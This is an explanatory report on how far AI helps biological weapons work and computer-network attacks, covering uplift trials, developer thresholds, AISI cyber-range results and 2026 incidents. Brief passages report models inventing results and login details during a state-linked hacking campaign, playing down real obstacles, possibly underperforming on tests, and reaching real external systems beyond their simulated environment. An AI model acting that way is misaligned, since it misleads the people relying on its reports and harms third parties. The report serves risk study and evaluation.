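So the AI of mid-2025 failed partly at the kind of work it was supposed to be good at. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32 per cent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 per cent in the internet group. This estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly were probably also the more careful workers. Most of them would still have had to complete the virus task, which more than four in five people in each group failed.

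The results also suggest that a few able participants did well at everything. If success at the DNA task and the virus task had been unrelated, only about two people in each group would have managed both, but four people in one group and five in the other completed the whole core. Hong and colleagues found no type of person whom AI helped more than others, though they could check this only for growing cells because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks.

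### A smaller laboratory study

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller study, published in December 2025. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory spent three days trying to get common bacteria to make a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

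Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four out of five in the AI group had succeeded. The researchers report a total of three successes for the other group, but their account of the individual attempts adds up to two. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the comparison even less reliable. The study adds almost no quantitative evidence to the Active Site trial, and the researchers present it as a pilot.

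In early sessions, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, because they expected beginners to prefer being shown to reading. Participants found it distracting and went back to text. It also kept giving instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The model the researchers eventually used did not have this problem, but some volunteers complained that its long, detailed answers slowed them down.

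### Beginners at a computer

The results look very different when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and worked on longer problems, usually one each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems.

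AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 4.16-fold improvement (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. Even the bottom of the interval is a substantial gain, and the Active Site trial found no comparable gain.

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting benchmark on which an OpenAI model had already outscored most virologists. Each question offers several statements about a laboratory problem, and the person has to pick out all the correct ones, which helps to explain why even specialists score poorly. Beginners scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, while experts without AI scored 22 per cent. On a set about human pathogens, AI raised beginners' scores from 10 to 41 per cent, while experts scored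 31 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight sets, and beginners with AI beat the experts on three of them. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 33 per cent and the beginners 25. The comparison somewhat favours the beginners, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, while the design gave beginners ample time. Experts with AI might well have beaten both groups.

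AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem on which beginners scored 53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without. Everyone working on it had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's benefit because participants no longer needed help finding the right source. They also report that they left out part of the instructions by mistake and that the models sometimes refused to help, so the result is only suggestive. If their explanation is right, some of the benefit on the other sets came from better searching, which matters less to an attacker who already has good documents.

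### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

Both trials tested beginners with similar models from the first half of 2025, so neither the age of the AI nor the choice of beginners explains the gap. Much of the gap arises because the experts who wrote the virology questions had already identified each problem and described it in technical language. In the laboratory, beginners have to notice that something has gone wrong, decide which details matter and describe them. Hong and colleagues think that beginners often lacked the background to do this, or to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer.

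Laboratory work also requires somebody to act on a correct answer, which a test does not. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the Los Alamos study, argues that a protocol can be correct in the abstract and still fail because the beginner doesn't know which tube or setting it refers to, or what to do when the expected result doesn't appear. A wrong choice at the bench can also waste days and undo earlier good work, whereas a wrong answer on a test loses one mark.

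Text may be a poor way to teach some laboratory skills. A video can show how a practised person holds an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI rated it above any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. These findings support a narrower form of the tacit knowledge argument, in which beginners can pick up some skills without a teacher but learn them better by watching than by reading.

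*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares the two trials, concludes that AI is reducing the intellectual bottlenecks faster than the physical ones. That is a fair summary of the two main results, but the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues shows that some of the bottlenecks that looked physical in the Active Site trial were intellectual.

### How far the results carry over

The Active Site trial's 2025 result doesn't measure what current models can do, because the models it used are out of date. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the later weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they give much better answers to badly worded questions. Both changes should help beginners in particular. But more people would not necessarily finish, because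 even with better advice on the DNA task, they would still have to do the later, hands-on work.

A repeat with newer models would settle this, but no completed laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public as of early December 2026. The closest is a small planning exercise in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection. Beginners wrote plans for reconstructing a virus with help from either Reflection's own model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection acknowledges that the exercise was too small to give a statistically significant result. It also had no group working without AI, so it could not show how much either model helps compared with having no AI. Reflection says that its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

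The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to one of its organisers, who argued on METR's website for a new trial every six months. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed did not expect a dramatic change. Their median prediction was that 7 per cent of the AI group would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They had overestimated AI the first time and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that AI has tended to beat forecasters' expectations on benchmarks.

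Another objection is that the volunteers did not get as much help from the AI as they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that AI alone scored 49 per cent on the molecular biology test, almost twice as much as beginners using AI. Some of the beginners evidently overrode or ignored good answers. In the laboratory, participants' use of the models varied widely, but heavier users did no better at growing cells. That counts against the simplest form of the objection, that people only needed to use AI more. They may have needed to use it better, and a determined attacker would have more time to learn how than the four hours of training that Active Site provided.

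The tasks were also harmless stand-ins, and easier than the real work. Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, split the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of them. The virus it chose is easier to produce than many dangerous ones. An attacker would have to obtain everything, set it up in secret and complete the whole project, and would still not have a weapon. The real completion rate for beginners over the same period would therefore be lower than 5 or 7 per cent. The difference AI makes could be larger or smaller than in the trial, because AI might be especially good, or especially bad, at the parts the trial left out.

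Automation could change which parts of an experiment need a person. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a case that neither trial covered, in which a beginner designs an experiment with AI and leaves the bench work to trained staff or robots. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses such a laboratory, built by scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. AI agents there turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. People still had to build and configure the laboratory, prepare and restock its supplies, and step in when machines failed. Its demonstrations involved no cells or animals, and its developers did not test whether beginners could use it for anything dangerous. The laboratory's staff supplied the practical skill instead of the user, so the laboratory would help an attacker only if the staff failed to notice what they were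 making.

Finally, paid student volunteers work under different conditions from terrorists. The volunteers couldn't study the tasks at home, ask anyone for advice or post questions on forums, and they had to stop after eight weeks. A committed group could do all three, continue for years and replace members who showed no talent for the work. But it would have to hide, which makes asking for advice and buying equipment riskier. A trial with volunteers can't reproduce persistence like Breivik's, or the secrecy and haste that hampered Aum.

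A group could also recruit someone with experience in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

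## Help to trained biologists and state weapons programmes

A biologist with years of laboratory experience already has most of the practical skill that the volunteers in the novice trials lacked. Such a person may instead need knowledge of a neighbouring field, a design, or a plan for the whole project, and a language model can offer all of these. A trial in which AI did little for novices is therefore poor evidence about how much it helps experts.

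Experts can also get more out of the same answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes red-teaming in which users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. Anthropic considered another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to be of limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up experts' work.

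### Which group matters more

Some biosecurity writers argue that AI will help experts before it helps novices, and that the help to experts matters more. When a model gets better at biology, experts can benefit immediately, but novices benefit only once the model can make up for nearly everything they lack. If so, a developer that waited for novices to succeed in a trial would learn of the danger late. Past attackers also often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that a senior scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

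The usual reply is that experts are few and seldom want to attack anyone. If one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if able to, there would be 300 such attackers among 300 million people, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous. Experts are also more visible because they work among colleagues who understand what they are doing and in institutions that keep records.

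This reply is fairly strong for lone attackers, though a ratio of 1,500 is possible if a novice's chance of success is close to zero. Visibility is less reassuring, because the FBI took almost seven years to settle on its suspect in the 2001 case. The reply hardly applies to governments, which don't need to find a biologist who already wants to kill people. They can hire biologists, order them to do the work, and conceal its purpose from some of them.

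The 2001 case also shows that AI can have little to add when someone is already an expert. It would probably most help trained people with one or two gaps in their experience, such as a good microbiologist who has never worked on the relevant kind of organism.

### Trials with experts

In 2024 OpenAI published *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on planning tasks. Some had GPT-4 and the internet, and the others had only the internet. GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experts' larger gain fits the idea that training helps people use AI.

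Later trials found larger effects. In late 2025 Anthropic tested people with doctorates on a virology planning task, and those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a trial with 33 biologists who also had doctorates. Those with AI earned 64 per cent of the available marks and those without it 37 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The graders judged that even the best plans were not fully viable.

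Anthropic has since tested whether AI lets general biologists do specialists' work. In its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, it paired five biologists with doctorates with people skilled at using language models, and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams included specialists in the field and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

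That is suggestive, but there were only five teams. All of them used AI, so the exercise can't show how far apart the generalists and specialists would have been without it. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise didn't test this.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, which had 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. In one scenario, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions written with the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission to date had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

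Fifteen working days are about 120 hours, so on the graders' estimate the model made this planning roughly 7.5 times as fast. How much this would shorten a whole project depends on how much of the project is planning. The total time would fall by about 9 per cent if planning takes up a tenth of it (0.1 × (1 − 1/7.5)), and by 43 per cent if planning takes up half. The trials do not show which figure is closer, because they tested only written work. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts in the laboratory.

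### What the developers' thresholds mean

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one is mainly about people with little training, and the higher one is about experts and new kinds of weapon.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Latest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them | Can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon | Treats Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower; judges Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below the higher |
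| OpenAI | Could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm ("High") | Could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the full work without people ("Critical") | Rates GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol "High" |

A developer can rate a model as reaching the lower threshold without anyone having shown a novice making a weapon with it. Anthropic calls its approach conservative and says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed the threshold. OpenAI also first applied its "High" rating as a precaution, without definite evidence that the models could help a novice to that extent. Developers have good reason to err on the side of caution because the ratings trigger protections, but this caution makes the ratings weak evidence that the danger already exists.

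Anthropic's judgment on the higher threshold relies heavily on specialists who try to plan a catastrophic attack with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers insights few people in the world could provide. For Mythos 5.1, the biologists' median score was 2, and no specialist in either biology or chemistry gave it a 4. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0.

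The company also said that Mythos 5.1 stayed below the threshold because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, was overconfident, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives much the same reasons why that model stayed below the threshold; it had not improved on several of these weaknesses. In the November exercise, Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses but still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

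These are good reasons to doubt that the model can replace a leading specialist. They are less reassuring about a state, which may have enough competent scientists to catch the model's mistakes and supply the judgment it lacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, acknowledges that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still placed the model below the higher threshold, but called that decision much less clear than those for earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company updated the threshold for novel weapons in August, so the June and November judgments may not have applied quite the same standard.

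Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents in detail, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put a model above it. He also expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The exercises measure what particular teams manage in 16 hours. If a better way of working, such as having several models criticise each other's plans, could fix the remaining weakness, scores could rise slowly for months and then jump. Mowshowitz does not identify a jump that the tests have missed. But the tests would need to be more sensitive, or more frequent, if AI is also speeding up the development of new models, and he cites METR's estimate that research at Anthropic is going about 1.9 times as fast because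 of AI.

OpenAI's latest models raise a similar difficulty. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for a "High" rating from those for "Critical". Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes new exploratory tests of research ability, including one that asks a model to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. Such tests are closer to an expert's needs than questions with known answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports small progress on the "Critical" tests and a slight fall on the lower-level ones. He doubts that the models deserve a "Critical" rating but isn't confident, partly because a model might deliberately underperform when it recognises a test.

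An outside assessment also found no sudden jump in capability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22 per cent for experts. The model scored about three points higher than its predecessor on that test but did worse on a test of highly specialised biology. However, in an assessment of earlier OpenAI models, SecureBio had called their potential to help experts with sophisticated planning a critical concern.

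Google's September 2025 framework defined its "critical capability level" for weapons of mass destruction by how much a model helps actors with low to medium resources, which leaves out the best-equipped states. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had not reached that level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers a new assessment against its capability levels, outside testing, and checks for deliberate underperformance by the model.

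### Tools that design biological molecules

Besides chatbots, scientists use specialised AI tools that learn from biological data and propose new molecules. These tools are more useful to experts and states than to novices, because users generally need training to choose a worthwhile problem and judge the output.

The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, rated 57 leading tools by how much they could contribute to misuse and how easily people could obtain them. It put 13 in the group that most needed action, and eight of those were fully open. The index did not assess whether anyone had used a tool to make a better weapon.

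*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, concluded that AI tools could help design relatively simple biological components but not an entirely new virus. It also found that suitable data were scarce and that people would still have to make and test any design physically. Later research has weakened the conclusion about what the tools can design. Designs still need testing, which favours states because they have laboratories, staff and time for repeated failures.

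General models are also making the specialised tools easier to use and to rebuild. When SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to reproduce published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, a version without biological safeguards reached 78 to 107 per cent of the reference performance, depending on the tool. Keeping such a tool private may therefore offer limited protection if its makers publish a full description of how it works. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5, one of its own life-science models, as "High" but below "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes the successor model as having "trust-based access".

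### What held state programmes back

The large state programmes of the twentieth century had money, laboratories and trained staff, so their difficulties suggest what an AI would have to fix. The fullest study of these difficulties is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that how governments organised the work often mattered more than the science.

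The United States ran an offensive biological weapons programme from the Second World War until President Nixon ended it in 1969. It employed about 4,000 people during the war. The Soviet programme was much larger, and by some estimates employed as many as 60,000 people at its height. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its work behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat.

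Some of the Soviet difficulties were scientific. The state had suppressed genetics for years because it conflicted with the officially favoured theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Soviet molecular biology was far behind when the expansion began. An AI trained on the foreign literature would have helped to close this gap. But the original cause was political, and a government that punishes scientists for correct results might also ignore correct advice from an AI.

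Secrecy caused other problems. Managers split the work between sites and told many scientists only what they needed for their own part, so people could not easily learn from colleagues' failures. When the Soviet authorities moved production of an existing weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, the staff needed several years to make the process work, even though they had detailed written instructions and experienced people from the older sites. This is some evidence against the idea that a state mainly lacks information, since the programme already had it.

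Iraq started with fewer specialists and bought much of its equipment and materials abroad. It built up its programme from the mid-1980s and had filled bombs and missile warheads by the 1991 Gulf War, but the weapons were crude and it never used them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Iraqi managers who feared the leadership and rushed to show results. South Africa's smaller programme, Project Coast, suffered from weak oversight and managers who pursued their own financial interests. Better scientific advice would not have fixed these management problems in either programme.

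Four countries are a small sample, and much of the record comes from defectors, inspectors and participants with reasons to exaggerate or conceal. Scientific and organisational problems are also hard to separate. Poor management can keep a laboratory from solving a scientific problem, and a good adviser can sometimes rescue a badly managed project.

### What AI would change for a state

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites US intelligence that several states probably maintain offensive biological weapons programmes, and notes that sophisticated users hide their intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". The phrase describes what the work could lead to and does not prove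 that the scientists intended to make a weapon.

AI would be most useful to a state as a substitute for specialists it cannot recruit. In its document on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic interpreted its higher threshold similarly, partly as lifting a second-tier state programme to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one. A government with competent biologists and decent laboratories but no world-class experts fits the second-tier description. A country that already leads in biology has less need of such a substitute, though AI could still save it time.

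AI might also ease some of the organisational problems. A system with access to a whole programme's records could pass lessons between teams that were not allowed to talk to each other. But the experience at Stepnogorsk suggests that written records would leave out much of what the teams needed, and a single system holding all the records would be a serious security risk for a secret programme. Current models also tend to play down obstacles. In tests, Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and reassured users that real obstacles were not a problem until they challenged it. Few people would challenge it in a programme where everyone is afraid to report bad news.

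More worryingly, AI might let a state do the same work with fewer people. Western governments learned much of what they know about the Soviet programme from scientists who defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. A programme with a few dozen staff and an AI would have fewer potential defectors than one with tens of thousands, and would need fewer buildings that could attract suspicion. Present models cannot replace staff on that scale. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including weapons development, and judged in September that Mythos 5.1 did not cross it.

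## AI systems that break into computer networks

Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so an AI model with the right access can carry out an attack as well as explain it, whereas a biologist who gets good advice from a model still has to do the laboratory work. Besides knowledge, a hacking group needs people to look for weaknesses, try things that mostly fail, and keep track of what they have found across dozens of machines. An AI that does this work could help a group that is short of skilled staff far more than advice would.

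### How much of the work AI does

AI can take part in a hack at three levels. As an adviser, it answers questions or writes pieces of code, and a person carries out the attack. As an operator, it does most of the work while a person picks the target and makes the main decisions. It can also work alone, given only a goal such as taking control of a network.

An AI adviser mainly helps people who lack knowledge. An AI operator does some of the work, so a small team can attack more victims at once, although someone on the team still has to decide what is worth attacking and notice when the AI is wrong. An AI that works alone could carry out an attack for a person with no hacking skill. The version of the military claim that has no human attacker also depends on AI being able to work alone.

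A single attack can involve more than one of these levels. For example, an AI might break in on its own and then wait for a person to decide what to steal. Officials often report only that hackers used AI, which could mean any of the three levels.

The earliest evidence concerns hackers who used AI as an assistant. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft identified five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that had used OpenAI's models, mostly to look up information, translate documents and fix code. OpenAI judged that its models gave them only limited help. Those models are long out of date, and most later evidence concerns AI that does the hacking itself.

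### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests whether models can hack into networks without human help. It gives a model an objective on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control.

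In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each could use up to 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 attack steps, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8.

Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. Money can therefore replace some expertise, which matters most for novices.

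Step counts overstate what the models of that period could do, because the slower work came later in the attack. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69 per cent), but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range (43 per cent). AISI has since put the whole range at 20 hours, so these time estimates are rough.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten. With so few attempts, that improvement could be luck, but the newer version also finished a range with industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to do.

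AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts take to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly threefold growth a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

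For that measure, AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even with a small budget. AISI therefore can't tell how long a task would have to be for these models to fail. It also said the results did not show how the models would do against real systems with defenders.

The Last Ones was an easy target because it was weakly defended, AISI had planted a route through it, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted route. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber defence, helped review its design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy,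 our hardest cyber range* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, gives the results.

| Model | Range and budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The Last Ones, 10 million tokens | 1.7 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones, 10 million tokens | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | 22 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 attempts |
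| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but this does not prove that it always would, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do the same about one time in 20. Even that rate would be far higher than any AISI had seen on the easier range in the spring. Twelve median runs would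 cost about $2,000, so the price of computing would deter hardly anyone.

The range took five months to build, and AISI had expected it to stay difficult for some time. Some journalists contrasted those five months with the five hours the model took to complete it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and does not show how AI compares with human attackers. More interestingly, both Astra models did original research. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do on its ranges before.

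### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported in September that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is more relevant to someone who has stolen a model, has found a reliable way around its safeguards, or works for a government with a comparable model.

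The range also had automated protection but no human or AI defenders to investigate and respond, so the test could not show whether defenders would have noticed the models. A security team would have had 15 hours to spot a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra, but it might not have done so, because companies often take much longer to discover an intruder.

A mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively began with a foothold inside the network. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what AI can do once an attacker is inside a network than of how well it can break in. AISI plans to test these two stages separately in the next version.

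Other conditions made the range unlike a real company's network. One standard protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. As Thesis9 notes, a small network offers an attacker fewer ways in but is easier to navigate, so its size could have helped or hindered the models.

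AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve them. But it did not measure how much AI helps human attackers. A novice would have had almost no chance on such a network alone, so AI could account for nearly all of a novice's success. A leading state hacking team might have got through without AI, which would then mainly save the team time and staff.

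### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI gives its top cybersecurity rating, "Critical", to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessors "High", one level below "Critical". Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said that it could not rule out "Critical" for that model, and on 17 November it said that both GPT-6.2 models had reached the threshold. AISI thinks that Zero Energy supports the rating, because the Astra models met the second condition there. The result does support the rating, but the target was less well protected than the definition suggests, because the models had a foothold and faced no defenders.

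*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, provides evidence on the first condition. It describes a test that uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent respectively. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, "Elite".

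GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so either there were few challenges or people and models find different things difficult. The scores at least doubled between the two models, and the failure at the top level may not last. Irregular also tested whether models could carry out an attack from planning to completion, and the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent.

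OpenAI's cyber rating has stronger evidence behind it than its precautionary "High" rating for biology, because a government body has observed the company's models doing something close to what the "Critical" level describes.

### A state-linked espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic described what it called the first reported espionage campaign that AI had largely carried out. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a small number of these and took data. Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts and notified the victims.

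Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in this campaign, and that the hackers stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. The hackers set the goals, chose the targets, approved the more serious steps and decided what to take, so they still supplied much of the operational capacity.

If the estimate is right and people's time was the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations (1/0.2 to 1/0.1). The real gain was probably smaller because the hackers had to check Claude's claims. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, including login details that did not work. If checking took a tenth of the effort an operation would take without AI, the gain would fall to between 3.3 and 5 times. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts had predicted this kind of problem for state operators, but this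 state-linked group evidently found AI worth using anyway.

Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. Anthropic also did not name the victims, so outsiders can't judge how valuable the stolen data was. The account is good evidence that AI saved the group labour, but not that AI let the group reach targets it could not have reached before, since state-backed hackers had been breaking into similar organisations for many years.

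### When models reached real systems by accident

Developers have also seen AI break into real systems that nobody had directed it to. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached external systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed four such cases. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real.

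These incidents show that success in the simulated range tests can carry over to real systems, at least weakly protected ones. In most cases the models got in by basic means, so the incidents provide little evidence about hardened targets. They are also not evidence that a model wanted to attack anyone, since people had asked the models to hack and the models misjudged where they were doing it.

### Warnings in autumn 2026

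In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the most advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

On 24 November, according to CyberScoop, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, often cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Earlier that month, in *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC had also forecast that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

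The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published the results. Its post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), urged organisations to reassess their risks. The NCSC was judging what the models could do and did not report a new kind of real-world attack.

Four days later, on 5 December, the FBI warned that hackers had been running "SI-enabled campaigns" worldwide since at least October. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI under an executive order. The targets included government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure sectors, according to Skinner (2026), *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. That week the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools against federal civilian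 agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations.

According to *FBI warns hackers are using AI agents against government and infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026), the FBI said that these tools automate every stage from the first scan of a target to the theft of data. It called the attacks "largely automated", so people may still choose targets and decide what to do with stolen data. The reported campaigns therefore fall somewhere between AI as an operator and AI that works alone, but the FBI's description isn't precise enough to show where.

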